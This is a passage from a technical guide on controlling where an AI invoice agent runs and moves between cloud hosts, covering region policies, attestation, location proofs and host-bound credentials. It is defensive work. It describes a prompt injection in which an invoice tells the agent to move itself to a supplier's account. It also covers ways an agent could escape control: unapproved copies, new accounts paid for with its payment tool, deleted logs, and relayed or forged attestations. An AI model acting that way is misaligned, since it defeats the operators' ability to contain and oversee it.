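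Attribute rules tend to go wrong by admitting hosts that their author never considered. For instance, Google Cloud lets customers specify a group of locations, and it adds new regions to the group over time. According to Google Cloud's *Restrict resource locations*, the group "eu-locations" includes Warsaw, Madrid and Milan. The group "europe-locations" also includes London and Zurich, so an operator who picks it by mistake allows the agent to run outside the EU.

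Case-by-case approval can handle situations that the rules don't cover, but somebody has to review every move, and the agent may have to wait. A person who approves dozens of routine moves is also likely to stop reading the requests. The invoice agent's policy therefore uses a short list for accounts and regions, attributes for the class of host, and human approval only for exceptions.

### Why the agent may request a move but not approve it

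The agent may be the first to notice a reason to move, such as repeated timeouts when it calls a database in Dublin. It can then send the deployment service a request that gives the destination, the kind of event (a move, a fork or a sub-agent) and the reason. The service checks the request against the policy and, if it approves, creates the machine using credentials that the agent doesn't have.

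If the agent could approve its own requests, a supplier might be able to redirect it just by writing in an invoice that "processing must take place in the account below". An agent that accepted this instruction could move itself, along with the company's purchase records, to the supplier's machine. When a separate service approves requests, the agent may still ask to move, but the service refuses because the supplier's account isn't in the policy.

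This protection is lost if the service can be persuaded to approve a move. The service should base its decision on the destination and the kind of event, and keep the reason only for the record, because the model wrote it after reading the invoice. The six agencies suggest using a second agent to check new tasks against policy before execution. That may catch some mistakes, but a second model reading the same invoice could be misled by the same sentence, so it shouldn't be able to approve a move alone.

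The agencies' recommendations on privilege also support not letting an agent decide where it may run. The agencies recommend that organisations prevent agents from changing their own privileges, and from starting unapproved delegations that lack an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants. System designers or operators, not the AI system, should decide when an action needs human approval. Each agent should have only the privileges its task requires, limited to exact resources, operations and timeframes, with credentials that expire when the job ends.

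The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners use the example of a procurement agent to show the risk of reviewing permissions only when an agent is first deployed. An organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow inherits all that access, and can alter contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert. The agencies recommend checking identity and authorisation at every request, through a central decision point. By the same reasoning, the deployment service should check each move against the current policy, even if the agent made the same move last week.

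The agencies also advise organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An agent with access to a company's payments fits that description poorly, even with a limit of 100 units.

### How the large clouds enforce location

A deployment service can refuse a request, but an employee might bypass it and start a machine directly. The large cloud providers therefore offer central rules that apply across a customer's accounts, whichever program makes the request.

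Amazon Web Services (AWS) lets a customer group its accounts into an organisation, with one management account at the top. Administrators can attach a service control policy, which limits what users and programs in the other accounts may do. AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* explains that these policies grant no permissions themselves. A user can take an action only if the service control policies and the user's ordinary permissions both allow it, an intersection like the agent's effective authority in Dublin.

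A sample in AWS's *General examples* fits the invoice agent. It denies requests to any region except Frankfurt (eu-central-1) and Ireland (eu-west-1). It exempts two administrator roles. It also exempts a long list of global services, such as identity management, because they have endpoints in Virginia. AWS warns that the list may not include its latest global services.

Administrators can also write the rule as an allow list. AWS now accepts a region condition in a statement that allows actions, so a policy can permit only named services in named regions. For this to work, administrators have to replace the default policy, which, according to AWS's *Strategies for using SCPs*, allows all services and actions.

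Google Cloud's equivalent is the resource locations constraint, which limits where customers can create resources such as virtual machines and storage. If a request breaks the rule, it fails with an error that names the location and the constraint. The failed attempt also appears in the audit log, which is useful because it may be the first sign that someone tried to start an agent in the wrong place. (Google's list of locations has a region in Frankfurt but none in Ireland, so the invoice agent could not make this particular move within Google Cloud.)

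Microsoft Azure's built-in "Allowed locations" rule denies any resource whose location is not on the list of allowed locations. *Azure Policy definitions* gives the rule's exclusions. For resources that already exist, Microsoft provides a compliance dashboard and tools for making them comply.

| | AWS region condition | Google Cloud resource locations | Azure allowed locations |
|---|---|---|---|
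| When the rule applies | At each request to an AWS service | When someone creates a resource | When someone deploys a resource |
| Existing resources in a forbidden region | The customer loses access to them | They continue to work | The dashboard can report them |
| What the rule leaves out | The management account, exempted global services, and roles that AWS's own services use | Global resources, resources with no choice of location, unsupported services, and sub-resources of some services | Resource groups, directories for consumer log-ins, and resources marked "global" |

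If an operator tightens a policy while agents are running, Google Cloud's constraint neither finds nor removes agent hosts that are already in the wrong region, so the operator has to look for them with a separate scanning service. According to Google Cloud's *Services that support restricting resource locations*, the constraint also doesn't affect later updates to existing resources for one product, Apigee API hub.

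On AWS, an operator who forbids a region can lose control of a host that is still running there. *Configure the Region deny control*, which covers a similar rule in AWS's tool for managing many accounts, warns customers to make sure they have no resources in a region before denying it, because they will lose access to them. Losing access to a machine doesn't stop it, so an agent in a newly forbidden region could go on calling an outside payment service while most of the company's administrators could no longer shut its machine down. The operator should stop such agents before changing the rule, or keep an exempt administrator role that can stop them afterwards.

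As AWS defines it, its condition also covers only the region to which a user or role can make requests, not where the agent runs. A harness on a laptop in Brazil with valid credentials could therefore satisfy the rule by sending requests to Frankfurt.

A region rule can also block an agent's call to a model. Classmethod's *If you're using Bedrock in a Control Tower environment* reports an error with Bedrock, AWS's service for running models. Bedrock can route requests to other regions to improve availability, and the organisation's region rule blocked a request routed to Ohio. AWS suggests exempting Bedrock from the rule as one remedy. This gets the agent working again, but the rule then no longer controls where the model processes the invoices. A company that wants the text to stay in Europe would do better to choose a model service that processes it there.

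### Three requests under one policy

Suppose the company uses AWS and a disk in Frankfurt is failing. The agent requests a move to Dublin in the finance account. The deployment service confirms that the release has the operator's signature, the account and region are a listed pair, the new machine will use the company's image, and the request names the Frankfurt copy as the one to stop. It approves the move for one hour without involving a person. AWS's region rule also permits the new machine, and the Dublin host runs its own admission check before the agent starts.

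The second request is also for Dublin, but in the marketing department's account. The deployment service refuses it because that account isn't in the policy. AWS's region rule would have allowed it, since Dublin is an approved region for the whole organisation. If someone in marketing bypassed the deployment service and started a copy there, the company would need another way to protect the agent's data. AWS has a condition that compares the requesting account with a permitted account number, so the storage that holds the agent's memory can refuse every account except finance's.

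This barrier is even more important if the account belongs to someone outside the organisation, because service control policies bind only users and roles in the organisation's own accounts. If the finance account's storage grants access to an outsider, a service control policy on the finance account doesn't apply to that outsider. The rule on the storage does, because AWS checks it against everyone who requests access. The company can also check which network a request comes from. AWS (2025) introduced a condition that lets a storage rule accept only requests that arrive through private connections in chosen regions. Neither condition helps if somebody has already copied the memory elsewhere.

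In the third request, the agent stays in the finance account but asks to move to Virginia, where it expects faster responses from its model. The deployment service refuses, and AWS's region rule would block an attempt to create the machine directly.

The finance manager and the security officer could grant an exception for seven days, but an administrator would still have to add Virginia to the permitted regions in AWS and remember to remove it a week later. AWS's *Region deny control applied to the OU* describes region lists for separate groups of accounts, which could limit the exception to the finance group. But an account has only the permissions that every level above it allows, so permitting Virginia for the finance group has no effect if the organisation's top-level rule denies it. A quicker solution is to create the machine with one of the exempt administrator roles, as long as the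 agent itself never gets that role.

### Accounts and networks outside the cloud's rules

The rules in all three clouds apply only to accounts the customer controls, and this is their main gap. If someone opens an account with another provider and starts a copy of the agent there, the company can't restrict that copy through its AWS organisation. The company has to cover this gap by controlling which accounts people and agents can open or remove, and what can leave its network.

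An existing account could avoid the organisation's rules by leaving the organisation. One of AWS's sample policies prevents member accounts from doing this. AWS applies a policy called "BlockOrgEscape" to projects in a new service that it is releasing to a limited number of customers. This policy also stops users from closing accounts or accepting invitations from other organisations.

These rules don't stop an agent from opening a new account elsewhere, though it would usually need an email address and a means of payment. The invoice agent has a payment tool, and if its units are euros, 100 euros would rent a small server for several months. Restricting payments to registered suppliers, which already helps against invoice fraud, would also block such payments. Employees with company cards can still open accounts, so somebody should check card statements for cloud providers that the company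 doesn't normally use.

Outbound network limits restrict the outside addresses that a host can contact. For the invoice agent, the operator could block everything except the model service, the payment service, the company's mail server and the deployment service. The agent then couldn't upload its memory to an unknown server or open a remote shell there. The limits have to operate outside the agent's control, because an agent with administrator rights on its host could change a firewall running there.

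The six agencies list network egress (outgoing traffic) among the actions a person should approve when a mistake would have serious consequences. Approving every connection would be unworkable for an agent that calls its model at each step. A person could instead approve each new destination before the operator adds it to the allowlist.

Even a short list of allowed destinations leaves ways for data to get out. The agent can attach its notes to an email, and the model service routinely receives invoice text. Cloud storage is a less obvious route. Many customers of a storage service may share the same network address, so a rule that allows that address could let the agent write to a stranger's account. The operator therefore needs to restrict the receiving account as well as the address.

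If an agent gets past one of these limits, isolation can reduce the damage. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend dividing systems into segments and putting high-risk agents in separate domains. In one of their scenarios, an attacker compromises a scheduling component used by a customer-support agent, then moves through a poorly segmented system to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The invoice agent's policy follows this advice by keeping other departments' software off the agent's host.

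The agencies set no specific rules for regions or for moving between hosts, but their recommendations on isolation include giving agents no write access to logs. This matters for movement because an agent that could edit the logs in Frankfurt might start an unapproved copy in Dublin and delete the evidence. The agencies also want any request to delete logs or audit records to be quarantined until a person reviews and approves it.

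## Checking what the destination host is and where it stands

The invoice agent's placement policy allows it to move to a virtual machine in Dublin built from the company's own image. The deployment service can create that machine, but only a region name and an image label in the cloud provider's records indicate that it is the right one. Someone with administrator rights may have changed the software since, and a reseller may be running the machine in another country. Remote attestation gives the company signed evidence of the machine's hardware and software before it sends the agent's memory there. Evidence of location is harder to get. It usually comes from the provider, a satellite or mobile receiver, or the time a signal takes to reach the machine, and any of these can be wrong.

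### How remote attestation works

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes the parties involved. The IETF published it for information, not as a standard. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. A verifier checks the evidence, and a relying party uses the result to decide what to allow. In the move to Dublin, the attester is the new host, the verifier could be a service the operator runs, and the relying party is the issuer of the agent's payment token.

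The Dublin machine starts collecting the evidence when it boots. The first program it runs is stored in memory that is difficult to alter. This program measures the bootloader, which means computing a hash of it, and then starts it to load the operating system. The bootloader measures the core of the operating system, which can then measure the harness. Each program has to be measured before it starts, because a malicious program that is already running could report a false hash of itself.

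The machine has to keep these hashes where later software can't rewrite them. Many machines have a trusted platform module (TPM) for this, a security chip with a set of protected registers. Software can't write a value of its choice into a register. It can only ask the TPM to extend the register with a new measurement:

new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

Here H is a hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. The final value depends on every measurement and on their order, so a tampered bootloader makes the final value wrong even if everything it loads afterwards is genuine. Another component has to send the measurements to the TPM, as Birkholz and colleagues note, because the TPM doesn't inspect the machine itself.

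Next, the verifier sends a nonce, a random number it has not used before. The TPM signs the nonce and the register values with a private key, and the signed result is called a quote. The nonce prevents the host from replaying an old quote from when its software was still sound. The verifier can distinguish a real TPM from a program that imitates one by checking a certificate, usually issued by the TPM's manufacturer, for another key inside the chip.

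The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the register values with reference values for approved software. Somebody has to maintain those reference values, because each security update changes a hash, and a verifier with an outdated list will reject a correctly patched machine. The operator can compute the values for its own image.

The relying party then decides how far to trust the machine. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of the machine, from trust, a choice someone else makes about it. The issuer might give a token for the remaining 60 units to a machine that passes the check, and let a machine it can't verify read purchase orders but not make payments.

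### Confidential virtual machines

A cloud provider usually runs several customers' virtual machines on one computer, using a program called a hypervisor. The hypervisor can ordinarily read the memory of every virtual machine it runs, including the invoice agent's notes and tokens. A confidential virtual machine keeps its memory encrypted so that the hypervisor can't read it. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. The processor measures the virtual machine as it launches and signs a report with a key that the verifier can trace to the chip maker. The report can include data from inside the virtual machine, such as the verifier's nonce.

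Virtual machines can also have a virtual TPM, which does the chip's job in software. The provider normally runs it, so its quotes are only as reliable as the provider's hypervisor.

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) points out that the processor's report identifies the chip and the code but contains no evidence of where the chip is. This affects security as well as compliance with rules on data location. TDX and SEV-SNP protect against malicious software on the host and against someone who passively reads the memory chips. Their makers explicitly exclude attacks that insert equipment between the processor and its memory, which researchers have carried out for under $1,000. A confidential virtual machine is therefore safer in a guarded data centre than in an attacker's office, but it produces a valid report in either place.

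### Proving software and place together

If the company checks only the Dublin host's software, an approved machine in Virginia could pass. Checking only the location would let through a compromised machine in Dublin, and a compromised machine could also report a false location. Even genuine proofs of both are not enough if they come from different machines.

Krishnan, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Proof of Environment Attestation Profile*, propose putting both kinds of evidence under one TPM signature. The attesting machine, which they call a "location anchor host", contains a TPM and a source of location data, such as a satellite receiver or a mobile modem. It also runs a "workload identity agent", a conventional program that assembles the evidence and, in one arrangement, passes credentials to other programs on the machine.

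The relying party first issues a nonce. The identity program collects the location and computes a single hash, D, over these items:

- the TPM's public signing key
- a hash that ties this key to the location sensor
- a hash of the location data
- the nonce and the time
- the hash of the identity program itself
- a setting that shows whether the exact coordinates are hidden

The TPM then signs a quote containing D and the register values. The verifier recomputes D and checks the signature. It also compares the software measurements with approved values and checks that the location is within an approved area. If someone changes the coordinates from Virginia to Dublin, D no longer matches. Copying Dublin's location data into another machine's evidence also fails, because that machine has a different signing key.

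This ties the host, its location and the identity program together, but does not yet include the invoice agent. Krishnan and colleagues leave the link between the identity program and individual workloads to a separate draft. One of their intended uses is an AI agent platform that issues credentials for sensitive operations only when the machine proves its integrity and location. They recommend repeating the attestation when a machine moves, because its new location may be unacceptable even if its software is unchanged.

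The draft acknowledges that location sensors can be deceived, and a TPM will sign whatever coordinates it receives, including those from a fake satellite signal. Krishnan and colleagues therefore recommend using satellite signals with cryptographic authentication, which Europe's Galileo system provides, and having a mobile network operator confirm the location. The operator's confirmation arrives through a separate channel, so an attacker has to falsify both it and the satellite signal. Their suggested ranking puts a single unauthenticated satellite fix at the bottom, and authenticated signals combined with network confirmation and checks for sudden jumps in location at the top.

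A rented virtual machine rarely has either kind of receiver. In the draft, a cloud host's location is meant to come from the provider's statement of the host's region or zone. The signature shows that this statement belongs with the machine's evidence, but not that the statement is true. The public reference implementation can also fall back on a location in a configuration file, and the signature then shows only that someone entered that location.

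Coordinates also have to be matched to a legal jurisdiction, which requires a map that both parties accept. The draft leaves this to future work. The matching matters on the island of Ireland, where a host's side of the border determines whether it is in the EU.

This is an individual draft, which anyone can submit to the IETF, and it has no formal standing there. People at companies including JPMorgan Chase, Intel and Oracle wrote it and want it to become a standard. They asked a working group to adopt an earlier version, according to the slides for the IETF's *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads*. The version of 13 June 2026 expires on 15 December.

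### Relayed attestations

Suppose an attacker runs the invoice agent's confidential virtual machine on a computer in his office and also rents an uncompromised machine in a Dublin data centre. When the verifier requests evidence, the office computer supplies its processor's report and forwards the request for a TPM quote to Dublin. The report and the quote both have genuine signatures and contain the new nonce. A verifier that checks them separately will conclude that the agent is running in the data centre.

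Rezabek and colleagues call this a "mix-and-match" attack. Their defence links the processor's report to the TPM's quote, so that evidence from two computers no longer fits together. In its stronger form, for a customer who rents an entire physical server, it works as follows:

1. As the server boots, it records measurements of the hypervisor and the virtual TPM software in the physical TPM.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those measurements match the approved software.
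3. The physical TPM signs a hash of the virtual TPM's public key. The confidential virtual machine puts the hash of the same key into the processor's report.
4. The verifier checks that the key is the same in both places and that the nonce is new. It also compares the processor's measurements of the virtual machine with the virtual TPM's.

The cloud provider certifies the physical TPM as equipment in its data centre. According to Rezabek and colleagues, a virtual TPM's certificate chain often includes the region and zone. If the provider runs the virtual TPM, that chain can also serve as the provider's evidence that a machine is in Dublin.

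Matching measurements can't identify a particular computer, because two computers with the same software produce the same values. To identify the computer, the design relies on the provider's certificate for the TPM and on a unique processor identifier in the confidential virtual machine's report. These are most useful if the verifier can find out which processor and TPM belong to the same machine. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that providers could list their processors' identifiers, but expect the main difficulty to be persuading providers to publish this kind of information.

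A formal proof shows that evidence the verifier accepts must come from one physical machine, even if an attacker controls all the software on the host. The proof assumes that the chip maker's keys are sound and that the provider keeps attackers away from its hardware. The argument for the second assumption is that a provider would lose more in reputation than it could gain from an attack. The guarantee is weaker for an ordinary rented virtual machine, because the provider both runs the virtual TPM and certifies it.

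The checks add negligible delay for an agent that moves a few times a month. In series of 500 runs, a virtual TPM took about 0.3 seconds to produce a quote, a TDX report on Google Cloud took 0.05 seconds, and the comparison took 0.2 seconds. Rezabek and colleagues put the total at roughly 0.6 seconds. A physical TPM took 0.55 seconds and a TDX report on a local server 1.1 seconds, so the stronger arrangement could take nearly two seconds.

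Availability is a bigger obstacle. When Rezabek and colleagues surveyed the large clouds, only Google Cloud supported both arrangements, and it has no region in Ireland. AWS, which the wholesale company uses, did not offer TDX. It offered AMD's version, but that lacked the runtime measurements the comparison depends on.

### Estimating distance from network delay

The company can also check the provider's claim about location without relying on the provider or any special hardware. A landmark, which is a computer at a known location, sends a message to the host and times the reply. If the host is at distance d, the signal travels 2d in the measured time t. It can't travel faster than some speed v, so 2d ≤ vt, and therefore

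d ≤ ½ × t × v

In optical fibre, signals travel at about 200,000 km per second, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. If a landmark in Dublin receives a reply after 2 milliseconds, the host is at most ½ × 0.002 × 200,000 = 200 km away. Belfast is roughly 140 km from Dublin, so the measurement can't show whether the host is in Ireland or the United Kingdom. It does rule out Frankfurt, which may matter more after a move.

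| Round-trip time from Dublin | Greatest distance | Belfast (about 140 km) | London (about 460 km) | Frankfurt (about 1,090 km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| 2 ms | 200 km | Possible | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| 5 ms | 500 km | Possible | Possible | Ruled out |
| 12 ms | 1,200 km | Possible | Possible | Possible |

Even a reply within 1 millisecond wouldn't settle which jurisdiction the host is in, because parts of Northern Ireland are less than 100 km from Dublin. More landmarks help, since the host has to lie inside every circle. A reply to Cork within 3 milliseconds puts the host within 300 km of Cork. That circle includes Dublin and parts of Northern Ireland but excludes Belfast. The table also assumes that signals travel through fibre. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300,000 km per second, so if an attacker might use a radio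 link, the company should make each circle's radius 50% larger.

A dishonest host can make itself look farther away by waiting before it replies. It can't make itself look nearer if the reply must include something unpredictable from the message, because it can't reply correctly until the message arrives. A short delay is therefore evidence that something near the landmark replied. A long delay is only weak evidence of distance, because the host may have waited, the network may have been busy, or the signal may have taken an indirect route. A company that wants to show its agent is not in Virginia therefore has to show that the agent is close to somewhere else.

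Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tested this on rented graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. They first measured delays from a rented host, supposedly in Sofia, to 30 landmarks. The smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km and ruled out nine false locations, including New York and Mumbai, but not Reykjavik. A dishonest operator could also alter measurements taken from the host to show shorter delays than the real ones.

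Alpay and Alpay got much better results by measuring towards the host from RIPE Atlas, a public network of measurement devices. For a host with a B200 GPU, 169 devices responded. They discarded one whose delay was impossible for its registered location, judging that the location was probably recorded wrongly. The other 168 placed the host within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations. The nearest device measured a delay of 0.79 milliseconds, which means the host was within 79 km of it. For a host with an older V100 GPU, whose nearest usable device was farther away, 167 devices placed it within 270 km of the claimed site. An error of 44 km would be small enough to tell Dublin from Belfast, but an error of 270 km would not.

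An attacker can also relay the timing messages, for example by running the agent in Virginia and renting a small machine in Dublin that answers the landmarks and forwards everything else. Alpay and Alpay try to prevent this with a fingerprint of the GPU, based on tiny differences in how long each part of the chip takes to reach memory. During six hours at full load, the timings typically varied by only 0.09 clock cycles. The fingerprint also distinguished perfectly between two GPUs of different models, but the experiment did not test two GPUs of the same model.

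They argue that this closes the gap because a proxy can't reproduce the original GPU's fingerprint, but the proxy doesn't need to. The landmarks time a basic network reply, which the Dublin machine could send at once while the GPU in Virginia computes the fingerprint and returns it later. The certificate joins the two results with a hash, which shows that nobody altered them afterwards but not that one machine produced both. The invoice agent's host probably has no GPU anyway, because the agent's model runs elsewhere.

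A timed reply could exclude a relay only if it came from hardware that the verifier can identify. An ordinary TPM is far too slow. At 0.55 seconds per quote, the formula gives a radius of 55,000 km, which is more than the Earth's circumference. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes future AI chips with a security processor in a tamper-proof enclosure. Such chips could be designed to operate only after verifying that they are close to trusted landmarks. That might work for the model provider's machines, but not for an ordinary server running a harness.

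### What a valid attestation leaves unproved

An attestation of the Dublin host doesn't show what a model on another company's servers will do, and neither does a signature on the harness. If the model ran on the Dublin host, the model's hash could show that the operator had installed the approved version, but not how the model would respond to an invoice with false bank details.

The evidence can also become outdated at any time after the TPM signs it. Boot measurements record what the machine loaded, so they may not change if an attacker later exploits a flaw in a running program. A provider can also move a running virtual machine to another physical computer, which makes the location evidence out of date. Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not monitor a machine continuously, but think it is fast enough to repeat at intervals. If the operator repeats it every ten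 minutes, a change that the measurements can detect may still go unnoticed for almost ten minutes. The issuer can limit the damage by making the agent's credentials expire on a similar schedule.

Every attestation signature depends on a secret key inside the hardware. Researchers with physical access have extracted attestation keys from Intel's SGX, an older technology that TDX uses to sign its reports. An attacker with such a key could sign a report for an unprotected machine, and the signature would pass the verifier's check. Linking the report to a TPM might not expose the forgery, because the attacker could rent a genuine cloud machine and copy the hash of its virtual TPM key into the false report. The processor's identifier might still expose it, but only if the verifier can check the identifier against the provider's list.

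## Giving the agent credentials that work only on its current host

Attestation lets the issuer check a host before granting a token, but not control where somebody uses the token afterwards. Suppose the Frankfurt harness keeps a bearer token for the payment service in a settings file. The nightly backup includes that file, and a developer restores the backup on a laptop to investigate a bug. The laptop can now pay suppliers, and the payment service can't distinguish its requests from the agent's. A thief who obtained the file could also use the token from any country.

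Microsoft's *Proof-of-Possession (PoP) tokens* describes bearer tokens as the norm. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, used credentials taken from a deployed Google Cloud agent to read all the data in a customer project's storage. A fixed API key, which a program sends with each request like a password, is usually worse than a bearer token because it lasts for months. Kasselman and colleagues call such keys an "antipattern" for agents, partly because a key doesn't identify who is using it.

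### How SPIFFE and SPIRE identify a program

An agent can avoid storing a token if its host can prove what is running there. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for naming running programs and proving those names. SPIRE is open-source software that implements it. For the invoice agent, the process has three steps:

1. **Identifying the host.** A small SPIRE program runs on each host. (SPIRE calls this program an agent, but it involves no model.) When it starts, it proves to a central SPIRE server which machine it is on, for example with a document that AWS signs for each virtual machine, or with a TPM.
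2. **Identifying the program.** The harness asks the SPIRE program for an identity over a channel that exists only inside the host. It presents no password. The SPIRE program asks the operating system which process is calling, under which user account and from which file.
3. **Issuing the certificate.** The operator has already registered which name belongs to that program on that host. If the facts match, SPIRE creates a new pair of keys, and the server signs a certificate that joins the public key to the name.

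SPIRE replaces the certificate before it expires. In a demonstration from Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026), each certificate lasts one hour.

The restored backup on the developer's laptop would get no certificate, because the operator never registered the laptop. For the move to Dublin, the deployment service registers the harness on the new host and deletes the Frankfurt registration, so the registrations should always match the placement policy.

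If two copies of the harness run on one host from the same file and under the same user account, SPIRE can't tell them apart. An administrator of the host could also impersonate the harness. SPIRE gives the private key to the harness, so a snapshot of the virtual machine's memory will include the key, which would work elsewhere until the certificate expires. Kasselman and colleagues note that a TPM or similar hardware makes keys harder to extract, but they don't require such hardware.

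The operator also has to choose the right credential format. A SPIFFE certificate works only with its private key, but SPIFFE also defines a short-lived bearer token called a JWT-SVID, and anyone who copies one can use it until it expires.

### What an identifier says about location

A SPIFFE identifier looks like a web address. The wholesale company might choose this one:

`spiffe://wholesale.example/finance/invoice-agent`

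The part after the two slashes is the trust domain, the organisation or division whose server signs the certificates. The rest is a path the operator chooses. This identifier does not include the host, region, principal, task or number of running copies.

Google Cloud puts more into the path. Its sample agent identifier includes `projects/9876543210/locations/us-central1`, which shows the customer's project and the region, in Iowa, but not the physical machine.

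Including a location in an agent's name helps people reading logs, but it makes the agent harder to move. If the invoice agent's name contained "frankfurt", every service that had granted it access would need to be updated with a new name after the move. Kasselman and colleagues say that permissions, delegation and audit records depend on the identifier staying the same for as long as the workload identity exists. They let the credential include other attributes, such as attestation evidence. An agent that moves is therefore better off with a fixed name and a short-lived credential that records its current location.

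The IETF's Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) working group is developing a more general version of this scheme. A SPIFFE identifier is one kind of WIMSE identifier.

### Exchanging tokens to show who is acting for whom

The certificate proves that the invoice agent is calling, but the payment service also needs to identify the person the agent is acting for. OAuth token exchange, an IETF standard since 2020, can add this information. The harness sends the company's authorisation server a token that represents the finance manager, along with proof of its own identity, and names the payment service as the destination. If policy allows the delegation, the server returns a new token for that service.

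Such tokens are usually JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), which are signed lists of named fields called claims. In Kasselman and colleagues' draft, the `sub` claim names the user and `client_id` names the agent. Token exchange also defines an `act` claim, which identifies the acting party and can contain nested entries for earlier actors.

Services have to interpret a token's `sub` and `act` fields the same way. In Red Hat's demonstration, a user called Alice delegates to a summarising agent, and the resulting token has the agent in `sub` and Alice in `act`, which is the reverse of the standard. A service that followed the standard would treat Alice as acting for the agent, and might apply the wrong permissions or log the wrong party as responsible.

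Red Hat keeps the user's identity out of the certificates because SPIRE registers long-running programs, while people log in and out all day. The certificates identify the services at each end of a connection, and the JWT identifies Alice and her agent. A proxy beside the agent's service performs the exchange, so developers don't have to write code for it. An outsider who steals the JWT still has no certificate to connect with. But the JWT in the demonstration isn't tied to a key, so another program with a valid certificate might be able to use it unless the receiving service also checks which programs may present which tokens.

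### Tokens that require a key

A sender-constrained token prevents this by identifying the key its holder must use. In *OAuth Mutual TLS* (Campbell et al., 2020), an IETF standard, the harness and the service each prove their identity with a certificate when they open an encrypted connection. The issuer puts a hash of the harness's certificate in the token's `cnf` ("confirmation") claim. The service hashes the certificate the harness presents and refuses the token if the two hashes differ.

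This works poorly when a proxy sits between the agent and the service, because the proxy usually ends the agent's encrypted connection and opens its own. With DPoP, an alternative standardised in 2023, the harness signs a short proof for each request and sends it with the token. WIMSE's proof tokens work similarly. Each is meant for one recipient, expires quickly and includes a hash of the agent's identity token. It can also include a hash of a transaction token, which limits the proof to that transaction.

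Moving the token to another host is only as hard as moving the key it names. If the key is in an ordinary file next to the token, anyone who copies the folder gets both. An attacker who controls the Frankfurt host doesn't need to move either, because he can send requests through the harness.

The protection also depends on the receiving service checking the `cnf` claim, as Thales' *Mutual TLS (mTLS) Client Authentication* warns customers. The check is easy to get wrong. Microsoft's *Configure token binding with mTLS Proof-of-Possession (mTLS PoP)* contains a sample program for it that, as of May 2026, compared certificates only if the caller presented one. A thief who presented none would skip the comparison, unless the developer had set the server to require a certificate. The sample also read the token without verifying the issuer's signature, so a developer would need to add that step.

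*TLS-Session-Bound-Tokens*, an IETF draft from April 2026, goes further and ties a token to a single encrypted connection. The harness signs a value that comes from the connection. It does this once for each token and connection, so the method adds no work to later requests. The draft's main motivation is delegation through several agents, since each additional hop is another place where someone might copy a token.

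### The invoice agent's token before and after the move

Suppose the agent receives its last Frankfurt token at 09:00, stops at 09:20 and gets its first Dublin token at 09:25. With invented values, the two tokens might contain:

| Claim | Meaning | Frankfurt | Dublin |
|---|---|---|---|
| `iss` | Issuer | The company's authorisation server | Same |
| `sub` | Person the agent acts for | The finance manager | Same |
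| `client_id` | Acting agent | `spiffe://wholesale.example/finance/invoice-agent` | Same |
| `aud` | Service that may accept the token | The payment service | Same |
| `task` | Purpose | Check suppliers' invoices | Same |
| `budget` | Shared spending record | Record 17, with 60 units left | Same |
| `region` | Region the issuer approved | eu-central-1 | eu-west-1 |
| `cnf` | Hash of the required certificate | Frankfurt certificate | Dublin certificate |
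| `iat` | Time of issue | 09:00 | 09:25 |
| `exp` | Expiry | 10:00 | 10:25 |
| `jti` | Unique number of this token | 4811 | 4812 |

The company would have to define `task`, `budget` and `region` itself and make sure the payment service can interpret them. The Dublin host's own cap of 50 units isn't in the token because the host's gateway enforces it.

The `budget` claim refers to a shared record so that two copies can't each spend the remaining 60 units. The payment service should subtract every payment from record 17, whichever token comes with it.

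If somebody copies the sender-constrained Frankfurt token to Dublin at 09:30, the payment service will refuse it because the Dublin host has a different certificate. But a Frankfurt process that was supposed to have stopped still has the right certificate, so it can keep using the token until 10:00 unless the operator cancels the token. Sender-constrained tokens also don't prevent two hosts from each using their own token.

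Renewing an agent's certificate has a similar effect to moving the agent to another host. Ping Identity points out that a certificate-bound token stops working when the client changes its certificate. An agent whose certificate changes every hour therefore needs new tokens every hour, even if it stays on one host, so the operator will have automated token replacement before the agent first moves.

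### What to carry and what to leave behind

An agent that moves to a new host should carry references to its secrets, not the secrets themselves. New credentials should be obtained at the destination and the old ones cancelled. For example, the agent's files can say that it needs "the payment credential for invoice work", and the Dublin harness then requests one using its own certificate. The finance manager doesn't have to log in again if the authorisation server has kept a record of her original delegation.

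Secrets can be hard to find, since they may be in environment variables, saved browser sessions, debugging logs or old backups. An AI agent's secrets may also be in its conversation with the model. Kasselman and colleagues' rule that the model must never have access to credentials therefore helps when an agent moves between hosts, as well as against prompt injection. If the model sees a token, the harness will probably save it in the conversation history, which is part of the memory that goes to Dublin.

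Some suppliers' websites may accept only a fixed API key, which works from anywhere. The operator can keep the key in a vault, a separate service that stores secrets and checks who requests them. If the harness fetches the key from the vault, the key is on the host for a while and may end up in a log. It is safer to have a gateway add the key to outgoing requests, so that the key never reaches Frankfurt or Dublin and the move doesn't affect it.

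Cancelling matters most for credentials that can be used to obtain others. If a Frankfurt machine still has a certificate that the authorisation server accepts, cancelling its payment token achieves little, because the machine can request another. The operator should therefore cancel the token and also delete the SPIRE registration and the server's permission for the Frankfurt certificate. How quickly services stop accepting cancelled credentials depends on how they check them.

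### One identity per agent, per instance or per task

The invoice agent can keep one identity wherever it runs, get a new one each time it starts, or get a new one for each batch of invoices.

| One identity for each | What the payment log can show | Administrative load |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | That the invoice agent paid, but not which copy | Low: the permissions survive a move |
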